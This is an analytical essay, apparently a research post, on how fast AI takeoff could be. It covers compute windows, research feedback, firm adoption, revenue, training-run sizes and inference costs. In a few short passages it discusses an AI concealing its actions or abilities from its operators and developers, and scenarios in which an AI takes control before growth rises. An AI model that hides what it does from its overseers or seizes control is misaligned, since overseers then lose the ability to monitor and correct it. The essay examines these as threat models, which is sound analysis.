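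The analogy also partly supports Christiano. Below the threshold, one fission leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) fissions in total, where k is the multiplication factor. The total is two when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a thousand when it is 0.999. If discoveries in AI research led to further discoveries in the same way, AI would greatly multiply human effort well before the threshold. Yudkowsky could reply that the thousandfold effect takes thousands of generations to build up. If k rose from 0.9 to 1.1 within a few generations, people would see little of that effect beforehand.

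AI progress differs from a reactor in another way, because it doesn't die out below the threshold. Human researchers and a growing supply of chips keep it going, so the threshold only decides whether each doubling of effective compute takes less time than the last or more. A window of four OOMs is about 13 doublings. At Greenblatt's pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, the first takes three months:

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 13 doublings |
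|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 10 months |
| 5% shorter | 29 months |
| 0.1% shorter | 38.8 months |
| 0.1% longer | 39.2 months |
| 5% longer | 53 months |
| 20% longer | 12 years |

The two middle rows are on opposite sides of the threshold, but their crossing times differ by only about two weeks. Christiano is therefore right if the feedback only just passes the threshold while AI is inside the window. Tadepalli's central estimate fits this case, because a return of 1.07 shortens each doubling by at most about 4%.

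Yudkowsky is right if the feedback becomes much stronger than that, especially if the first doubling is quick. The top row uses the ratio from an earlier AI Futures Project model, and the bottom row uses the taste-only ratio from its December 2025 median. Davidson expects the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after full automation to take a month or less. If it took a month and each later doubling were 30% shorter than the one before, 13 doublings would take just over three months. That explosion would come after AI had crossed the window, so the crossing itself could still have taken years.

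Developers also often have to train a new model to benefit from a better algorithm, and a large training run can take months. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its takeoff model in 2026, the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

### How much the forecasts depend on guesses

Davidson's model contains many guesses, and critics have found that some of them strongly affect its results. One critic edited the code and found that small changes to how the model spreads tasks across the window could shift its forecasts substantially. Assuming that full automation is harder could even make the model predict earlier milestones sooner. The problem of crowded thresholds arises here too, because Davidson estimates the two ends of the window and interpolates everything between them.

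Davidson doesn't fully trust the model's output either. He lengthens takeoff by about 30% to account for delays in using AI, retraining staff and gathering data, but also puts more weight on very fast takeoffs. His final median is still three years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.3 and 20 years.

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight, partly because changing one parameter in the larger model could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier than the last. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers, a measure with a clearer endpoint.

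Forecasts from these models have mostly moved earlier. When the AI Futures Project put newer data into Davidson's model, its median date for full automation moved from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Ege Erdil, who wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* with Besiroglu, expects a longer wait. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil estimated that AI would need about another 30 years to do everything people can do remotely. In a debate that host Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2027 and all of them in 2040, the crossing would take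 13 years, slightly longer than the 90th percentile of Davidson's simulations.

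## Would weaker predecessors already be useful enough to make the change gradual?

Even if developers cross the compute window in a year or two, the change might be gradual if weaker AI has already transformed the economy. Christiano made this argument in 2018, when AI companies earned very little. By late 2026 there is enough evidence to check parts of it.

### Christiano's argument step by step

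The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone builds a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI is worth nearly as much.
3. Investors can see this, so they pay for the slightly worse AI first.
4. So economic growth rises well before the strongest AI arrives.

Christiano illustrates step 3 with a fundraising example. Suppose a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and then made enormous profits for six months. Unless investors missed that opportunity, the weaker AI would already have changed the world by the time the company trained the stronger one.

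The same reasoning applies to the six months before that, so by this argument the run-up should be long. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano expected AI's usefulness in each field to rise gradually until it matched people's. From then on, he thought, AI's impact would take about a year to double, not a few weeks.

### A precursor with most of the technology and little of the effect

Yudkowsky accepts step 1 but rejects step 2. In 1942 physicists in Chicago built the first nuclear pile that sustained a chain reaction. An hour earlier, the pile was almost the same but useless as a power source. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

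His example for AI is concealment. If an AI can hide 95% of what it does from its operators, they will probably catch it, so it has good reason to do nothing suspicious. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything is free to act, which makes it a threat even though the first AI is not.

Christiano replies that big leaps happen mostly where few people are trying. Individual AI projects often leap forward, but the best project in a crowded field has less room to, because it has already made the easy improvements. He attributes AlphaGo's sudden success to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. By the time AI could transform the world, he expects its developers to be competing with an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars.

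He also thinks Yudkowsky's view should predict more surprises along the way. If an AI that can end the world might appear suddenly, so might a product that earns $100 billion a year.

Step 2 is plausible for most paid work. A programming assistant that gets 70% of its tasks right is worth paying for, because a programmer can check its work and redo what it gets wrong. Step 2 is much less plausible for something like concealment, which is of little use until it is almost perfect. Christiano could therefore be right about the economy even if nobody could use sales to foresee the abilities that worry Yudkowsky most.

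### Regulation and secrets

Yudkowsky also doubts that useful AI would add much to economic growth. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save less than a day. An AI that built houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them. He expected AI's income to jump first in lightly regulated businesses, such as programming tools and romantic chatbots.

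Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and much else, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries tend to make the same mistakes together, citing their restrictions on immigration. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

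Yudkowsky objects to step 3 because investors may not know which approach will work. They could invest heavily in AI in general while one company spent $1 billion on the crucial idea before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane similarly came from a neglected part of a large industry.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the argument for simultaneous crossing. If ordinary pretraining takes AI across the window, investors are already funding the crucial approach.

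### What a narrow window leaves for weaker AI to do

The weaker AI's value depends on the width of the window. In Christiano's example, half the money buys 0.3 OOMs less compute. The earlier developer also misses six months of cheaper computing and better algorithms. At the rates in the slide deck on Davidson's framework, 0.1 and 0.4 OOMs a year, missing them adds another 0.25 OOMs to the gap. The earlier AI therefore has about 0.55 OOMs less effective compute than the later one.

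Suppose the later AI only just reaches the far end of the window, and that the tasks between 20% and 100% are spread evenly across it:

| Width of the window | Tasks the later AI can do | Tasks the AI from six months earlier can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 100% | 89% |
| 2 OOMs | 100% | 78% |
| 1 OOM | 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 OOMs | 100% | Less than 20% |

With Davidson's four OOMs, the earlier AI is indeed only slightly worse. With half an OOM, it hasn't even entered the window.

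A narrow window also makes it hard for growth to pass Christiano's test, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Below the window, AI can do less than 20% of cognitive tasks. Even if firms use it for a full 20%, output rises by only a quarter, by the same arithmetic as for AI research. If this happens over four years, alongside ordinary growth of 3% a year, output rises by about 41%, or 9% a year, which is less than the doubling the test requires.

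Growth of 9% a year would be about three times the normal rate, which people would clearly notice, but it's well short of a doubling. AI could produce far more than people did at its 20% of the tasks, but the work left to people would then limit total output. By this arithmetic, AI has to do half of all tasks to double output. In an evenly filled window that takes 18 months to cross, AI reaches that point after about seven months and can do everything 11 months later, which is too soon for a four-year doubling to happen first.

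Weaker AI can therefore be very useful without making the change gradual by Christiano's standard. The change is gradual only if developers cross the window slowly or AI below the window is worth much more than this arithmetic allows.

### Firms adopt AI more slowly than models improve

The arithmetic also assumes that firms use AI for everything it can do, and so far they don't. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI. About 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, so 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI in some form.

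Much of this adoption is superficial. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had done little beyond paying for subscriptions.

By contrast, a model stays at the frontier for months at most. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks. METR's recent measurements show time horizons growing tenfold a year. At that pace, a firm that spent three years reorganising around one model would end up with a time horizon about a thousandth of the newest model's.

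Factories were slow to benefit from electricity for a similar reason. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) describes how owners had arranged their factories around one large engine, which drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a better layout possible, but only for owners who were willing to redesign the factory. The gains didn't come until after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first power stations opened.

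### An 18-month window and a three-year lag

If every firm takes equally long to put a new ability to use, the delay postpones the change without making it more gradual. Suppose developers cross the window in 18 months, and every firm takes exactly three years to start using a new ability. On the day AI becomes able to do everything, firms are using what it could do 18 months before the window opened. The first effects of AI from inside the window arrive 18 months after that day. The whole change then passes through the economy in 18 months, as quickly as the abilities arrived.

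Real firms adopt at different speeds, which spreads the change out. Suppose that once AI can do a task, firms adopt it for that task at an even rate over one or three years. The table shows the share of the economy's cognitive work AI would be doing on the day it became able to do all of it. For simplicity, AI becomes able to do the first 20% on the day the window opens.

| Time to cross the window | Firms adopt over one year | Firms adopt over three years |
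|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 10% |
| 18 months | 73% | 30% |
| 3 years | 87% | 60% |
| 8 years | 95% | 85% |

If the window lasts 18 months and adoption takes three years, AI would be doing only 30% of cognitive work when it became able to do all of it. Firms would need another three years to finish adopting it, so the economic change would take four and a half years. That might feel gradual to someone following the economy, but most of the change would come after the strongest AI existed, the reverse of the order Christiano predicts.

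Several things could shorten the lag. A firm that has connected AI to its files and software can often switch to a newer model without repeating the work. New firms have no old procedures to redesign, and Allen notes that younger firms are active users of AI. Most importantly, a capable enough AI could join a company much as a remote employee does, and help with the reorganisation. Christiano thinks current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and the AI in between will take an intermediate time.

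The adoption lag is probably shortest inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research before they release it. If so, AI will speed up its own crossing to human level before it speeds up most other work. That makes a gradual run-up less likely, because the crossing will end sooner, while the rest of the economy is still adopting older models.

### Revenue has grown quickly, but not from nowhere

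Revenue is the best evidence that people find today's weaker AI useful. The Fortune article *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is a twelvefold rise, to an annual rate of $68 billion.

In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would start out worth less than $10 million a year and roughly double in value every year. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that, by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. But it did not jump from near zero, since first-quarter revenue was already about two-fifths of second-quarter revenue.

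If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach a rate of $1 trillion a year after seven more quarters, in mid-2028. The slowdown makes that unlikely, but the calculation shows how quickly revenue could become large enough to matter to the whole economy.

Revenue can also understate how useful AI is. Yudkowsky pointed out that competing companies may earn much less than their products are worth to customers. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

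In 2023 Christiano suggested treating AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. On the slow view, AI revenue must reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. On the fast view, the explosion could begin at any level of revenue, and he spread that probability evenly over the six orders of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. Revenue was then about $1 billion, two orders of magnitude up that range, so a third of the fast view's probability was on levels that revenue had already passed without an explosion.

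Anthropic alone has now covered 3.8 of the six. On Christiano's assumptions, the chance of getting this far without an explosion was only 36% under the fast view and 100% under the slow view. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should now put about 73% on the slow view.

One critic replied that a fast takeoff implies nothing about revenue from ordinary AI, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Someone can expect today's AI to become a huge business, perhaps as important as the internet, and still expect a different kind of AI to cause the explosion. This is a fair objection to the 73%, but it is harder to make for someone who thinks today's pretrained models will themselves cross the window, because the revenue then comes from earlier versions of the same AI.

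### Investors are paying in advance

In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to reach trillions, mostly in the hope of future profit, and thought AI revenue would probably reach trillions too. Yudkowsky said that spending and revenue on that scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

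The spending is now close to what Christiano described. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032, which averages $1.3 trillion a year. Much of this pays for serving customers rather than research, and revenue is much further from reaching the trillions.

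Investors are paying for weaker AI even though it is not yet producing the enormous profits in Christiano's example. Anthropic's accounts fit the idea that they are paying for future profit. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to spend about $895 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at its current rate.

Christiano also predicted that AI companies would bid up the price of their inputs, and that other production might stall as industry redirected its capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to push up overall inflation. Furman finds that other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction is down 22% in a year. AI may not be the main reason for those declines, but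 they fit Christiano's account.

All this is evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of investors who overlook AI until late. But in a follow-up the next day, he allowed that the decisive AI might emerge during a gold rush, and said he would still expect everyone to die.

### GDP and productivity have hardly changed

The effect on the wider economy is far smaller. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the American economy with a version that had no data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. About three-quarters of the extra investment went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP. The estimate rises to about 0.6% if it includes the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

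Neither figure measures how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. The usefulness of AI should show up in productivity, where Furman calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Annual growth in American output per hour of work has risen from 1.5% to 2.2%, according to Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. If that lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. But Carollo and colleagues think the rise probably reflects causes that came before generative AI spread. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026 after removing the effects of more equipment and of working people and machines harder.

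In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He thinks the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, measured productivity first falls while firms spend time and money learning to use a technology, then rises as they benefit from it.

Furman described something similar in an interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). He divides firms into those still working out how to use AI, those that hardly use it, and perhaps 10% that have made it pay. Most firms are in the middle group. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He says firms use only a small part of what models can already do, so they would have more to draw on even if models stopped improving.

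He therefore expects productivity growth to reach about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In 2021 Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. The productivity data do not yet show any sign of such growth.

But we should expect small effects at the current level of revenue. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about 0.2% of American GDP. Even if all its customers were American and gained three times what they paid, their gain would be only 0.6% of GDP.

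So far, revenue and investment fit Christiano's prediction, while GDP and productivity fit the view that AI's abilities run ahead of its economic effect. Christiano's prediction about growth could still come true, but the time left depends on how soon more capable AI arrives. If Ege Erdil is right that full automation will take until about 2040, firms have 14 years to catch up with AI's abilities. If Kokotajlo is right to expect an automated coder by mid-2028, growth would have to rise almost immediately to come before it.

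### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

Kokotajlo argues that GDP is the wrong thing to watch in any case. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this and faster economic growth, but the two might depend on different AI abilities and arrive after different delays. For example, an AI company might only need to overcome its opponents to take control, whereas raising world output requires changing how millions of firms work.

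Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World output was still growing at about its old rate, and didn't really take off until around 1850. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect, but it shows that power can shift permanently without much change in growth.

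He gives two scenarios in which GDP would be misleading. In one, profitable AI products appear for years and alarm everyone, but firms adopt them so slowly that AI seizes control before GDP growth rises. People get plenty of warning, but it doesn't show up in GDP. In the other, a government gathers the country's computing power and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to take control but too expensive to change the economy quickly. The takeoff then counts as slow on Christiano's test, although people lost control near the start.

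Christiano still expected growth to come first when he discussed this with Kokotajlo. He thought firms could develop and release AI products far faster than earlier technologies, so they would have months or years to use each generation before a much better one arrived. The adoption surveys don't support that yet, although they mostly cover AI that can't do a whole job.

GDP would be a poor warning sign even without these timing problems. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that no line in the American national accounts identifies the effect of AI. RAND adds that GDP leaves out most of the benefit people get from free services, including chatbots.

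Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by what the world is like before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller AI failures come first, whether people understand the danger, how many groups have powerful AI, how much their systems differ, and whether life has already become strange. These questions are closer to what matters than GDP is, but none of them gives a number to plot.

AI companies' revenue responds within months, earlier than GDP, but it doesn't reflect models they haven't released. The amount AI speeds up AI research may be a better early sign, because AI companies adopt AI soonest. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, while productivity statistics showed almost no effect. But METR needed Anthropic's internal data to find this, so outsiders will get such warnings only if companies share their data. Shared data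 also wouldn't help much in the case Yudkowsky fears, where an AI hides what it can do from the company that built it.

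## When can smoothly growing compute still produce a jump?

A company trains one big model at a time, and nobody else can use it until the company releases it. What people can do with AI may therefore change in steps even if the world's computing power grows steadily. Most of the calculations so far leave out these steps because they treat effective compute as growing a little every day. The size of the steps depends on how companies use their chips, how much of a job AI must get right before it is useful, and what the finished model costs to run.

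### A tenfold step across a narrow window

Except for GPT-5, each of OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT models has used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Suppose a company's computing power grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, and every two years it trains a new flagship model with ten times as much effective compute as the last. If the compute window is one OOM wide and the old flagship is at the start of it, the old model can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the new one can do all of them, with no release in between. If the company instead trained a model every six months, it would release models that could do 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of tasks, using the same supply of chips.

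The table shows how many percentage points of cognitive tasks AI gains from one step, if the step starts at 20% and the tasks are spread evenly across the window:

| Size of the step | 1-OOM window | 2-OOM window | 4-OOM window |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 times (0.5 OOMs) | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 10 times (1 OOM) | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| 100 times (2 OOMs) | 80 points | 80 points | 40 points |

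A step in compute crosses the whole window only if it is at least as wide as the window. Davidson's best guess is that the window is four orders of magnitude wide, so even a hundredfold step covers only two of those four.

The developer would see a more gradual change than its customers would. A training run with ten times the compute of the last one passes the old total a tenth of the way through, so most of the run falls inside the window. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. If a developer tested unfinished versions of the model during a run of that length, it would see the crossing take almost three months.

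Competition also makes the jumps between successive best models smaller. If four equally rich companies each increased their training compute tenfold in a single step every two years, evenly staggered, the compute behind the best available model would grow by a quarter of an order of magnitude every six months.

### Where a much larger run could come from

A company could make its next training run much bigger by moving chips from other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese AI companies. In principle, OpenAI could have made its final runs about ten times bigger without buying more chips.

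But companies use the other 90% for experiments that help them decide what to train. xAI's Grok 4 may be an example of a model that had too few of these experiments behind it. Epoch AI's website listed it in July 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Transformer reports that testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. If a company uses ten times more training compute but worse algorithms, its effective compute grows by less than one OOM.

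Moving chips to a large training run also takes them away from other work. Transformer reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months in 2025, when the company needed them for experiments and to serve customers.

Developers now have more room to make a sudden jump in the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI warned that growth in training runs "could come back with a vengeance". According to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), the largest data centre in late 2025 could complete more than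 20 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Lee expects a Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A single run using that whole site for three months would be almost 700 times the size of GPT-4's.

Taking chips from other users could add less compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had taken all the others, it would have gained only 0.8 to 1 OOM. In 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even this very large deal increased Anthropic's compute by only about a quarter, or 0.1 OOMs, from its level at the end of 2025.

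A government crash programme could combine these sources. The five best-resourced developers together had a little under half of the world's AI computing power, or at most three to five times OpenAI's. Pooling it and putting ten times the usual share into one run would increase training compute by 1.5 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. That is enough to cross a narrow window, but all five companies would have to stop most of their experiments.

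The end of a pause could produce a step of similar size. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for two years, but the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms kept gaining 0.45 OOMs a year. By the end, there would be 11 times as many chips and algorithms would be eight times as efficient, so the first new run could be almost two OOMs ahead of the last one before the ban. The step would be smaller if the ban reduced demand for chips, or if researchers couldn't improve their algorithms without large experiments.

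AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects to jumps from hardware on the general ground that if more hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using as much as they could. A jump therefore requires an opportunity to use more hardware to appear suddenly. The end of a ban would create such an opportunity, but spare chips inside a company mostly wouldn't, because the company could have used them the month before.

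Pretraining compute has taken at least one tenfold step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to predict how much this should improve GPT-4.5, and found that it matched or slightly exceeded the prediction. But the step took AI nowhere near all the way across the window, so either the window is wider than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or GPT-4 was still well short of its start.

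### Fifty steps in a row

Smooth progress can also look sudden when a job needs many things to go right. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes the job 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10-step job | 50-step job | 500-step job |
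|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

When a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, the improvement looks modest, but the model goes from almost always failing a whole 50-step job to usually completing it.

The rise from 0.5% to 61% takes longer if mistakes fall more slowly as compute grows. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, the rise takes ten months when each tenfold increase cuts mistakes to a tenth, and 2.8 years when it only halves them.

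Toby Ord has applied the same idea to time. As *Agent economics* summarises it, an AI agent's success rate falls with the length of the task much as a radioactive substance decays over time. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes about 25% of two-hour tasks, 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. If its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, grows tenfold a year, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it will complete 57% of eight-hour tasks after one year and 95% after two. Within a year, AI could go from almost never finishing a day's work to finishing it more than half the time, with no break in the trend.

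The whole economy changes that fast only if most valuable work has about the same number of steps. In the table, the 50-step job reaches 61% first, and the 500-step job reaches it only after mistakes become another ten times rarer. A mixture of short and long jobs would therefore become automatable gradually. Mertens and colleagues' results fit gradual change better than sudden change, since success on their tasks rose by only about ten percentage points in over a year.

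Even before AI can reliably finish a 50-step task alone, a person who checks each step can use it effectively, because at 90% reliability per step only about five steps need redoing. If a computer can check the final result, the company can repeat the whole task until an attempt succeeds. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is almost two in three. The company can then sell the ability early, but at 200 times the price of a single attempt.

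AI Impacts makes a similar point with guns. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be much better but also much more expensive. Bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical, but thinks nuclear weapons may support it, because explosive power per kilogram jumped while cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so.

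A missing skill can keep AI from doing a job, just as an unreliable step can. By the time a self-driving car can drive safely everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly when such cars arrive. AI Impacts replies that people can usually supply the missing skill in the meantime, as drivers did when they began using computers to navigate. This doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

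For AI, the missing skill might be noticing its own mistakes. If a model that is 90% reliable per step learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, its reliability rises to 99% per step. That one skill would raise its success rate on all 50-step jobs at once, from 0.5% to 61%.

### Sudden skills and sudden scores

Researchers disagree about whether large models gain new skills suddenly or only seem to. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews the dispute. In 2022 Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and described "emergent abilities", which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. On arithmetic, translation and some reasoning tasks, scores rose steeply or in a step as models grew.

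In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these steps came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives a point only if all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some of the steps might be real.

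This explanation makes jumps easier to predict, but they can still be harmful. A customer who needs the right total can't use one with only four of its five digits correct, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

More recently, researchers have looked for sudden changes that remain under a different measure. Hong and Hong trained a tiny model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and tracked the words it produced. Early in training, several measures of its vocabulary shifted together as it began to form whole words, while its loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence about today's models because the model had only 3.6 million parameters, and GPT-3 had almost 50,000 times as many. Counting correct words is also partly an all-or-nothing measure, since one wrong letter spoils a word.

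A clearer case is "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training examples. Researchers saw this in small networks trained on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorised their training examples and failed on new ones, then suddenly solved the new ones after much more training. Later work that Hong and Hong review found that the general solution formed gradually inside the network while its score on new examples was still flat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, has a section on such transitions and on internal signs that come before them. If those signs also appear in large models, developers could get some warning of a new skill.

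None of this shows that many skills appear at the same level of compute. A large model could learn thousands of small skills suddenly, each at a different time, and its average loss would still fall smoothly. AI would cross much of the window at once only if the sudden changes coincided or many skills depended on a single one.

### What a new ability costs to run

The chips that trained a model can start running copies of it as soon as training ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that they could run millions of copies, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes a much higher estimate from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who thought that the computing power used to create the first human-level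 AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

AI Impacts doubts that copying can cause a jump by itself. Software is easy to copy, but a new program, such as an audio player, usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. If human-level AI replaced almost-human-level AI on the same chips, the change would be small. Copying makes a jump bigger only if the new model is already far better than the previous one.

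The number of copies also depends on how long the model has to think. Forethought's typical figures for a model like GPT-4 are about 10 trillion training tokens (words or word fragments) and about 1,000 tokens per answer. By Forethought's rough formula, generating a token takes about as much computing as training on one, so the computing power that trained the model could produce 10 billion answers. A model that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer could produce only 100 million, so its first effect on the world would be a hundredth as large.

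Long reasoning also raises the price of running an AI. Forethought argues that the first AI able to do a person's job might cost more than the person, which would give researchers and politicians time to examine it before it spread. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise predicts fewer copies of an AI and a higher price for each if developers rely on long reasoning to serve customers.

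*CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* extends this into an argument about takeoff. CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If extra reasoning can substitute for extra training, a developer can preview the next model's abilities by letting the current one reason for much longer. A new ability would then be very expensive to use at first and spread as it became cheaper.

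Forethought's rule of thumb is that using ten times more compute per answer helps about as much as adding 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. Running a model for 100 times longer is therefore equivalent to adding 1.4 OOMs, or about 14 months of progress at Greenblatt's pace. If the window were one OOM wide, a developer whose model was at the start of it could run that model for 100 times longer and see capabilities from beyond the end of the window before training the next model.

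Extra reasoning gives a preview only for problems that the current model can eventually solve. One critic of the argument pointed out that no amount of extra computing would let GPT-2 solve problems from the AIME math contest. Another compared the model to a person who has failed to solve a problem for 20 years and probably won't solve it in 40. Long reasoning also may take little calendar time, since the second critic estimates that a model produces tokens about 300 times as fast as a person who thinks for eight hours a day. Nor can extra reasoning preview a design that nobody has built.

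Evidence on costs is mixed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate the cost of having AI do work that would take a person an hour. For GPT-5, this hourly cost rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human programmer costs. For o3, the hourly cost was $350 at the limit of the model's ability. Ord concluded that AI's practical uses would fall further and further behind its measured time horizon. He called the evidence moderate and suspected that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

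METR's data on individual attempts suggest much lower costs. When models succeed on tasks near their 50% time horizon, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and that share hasn't risen as models have improved. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks a model completes by a shorter horizon, so it overstates the cost of a typical success. The 3% figure may be too low for work in general, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. Still, it suggests that running costs have barely slowed the spread of new programming abilities.

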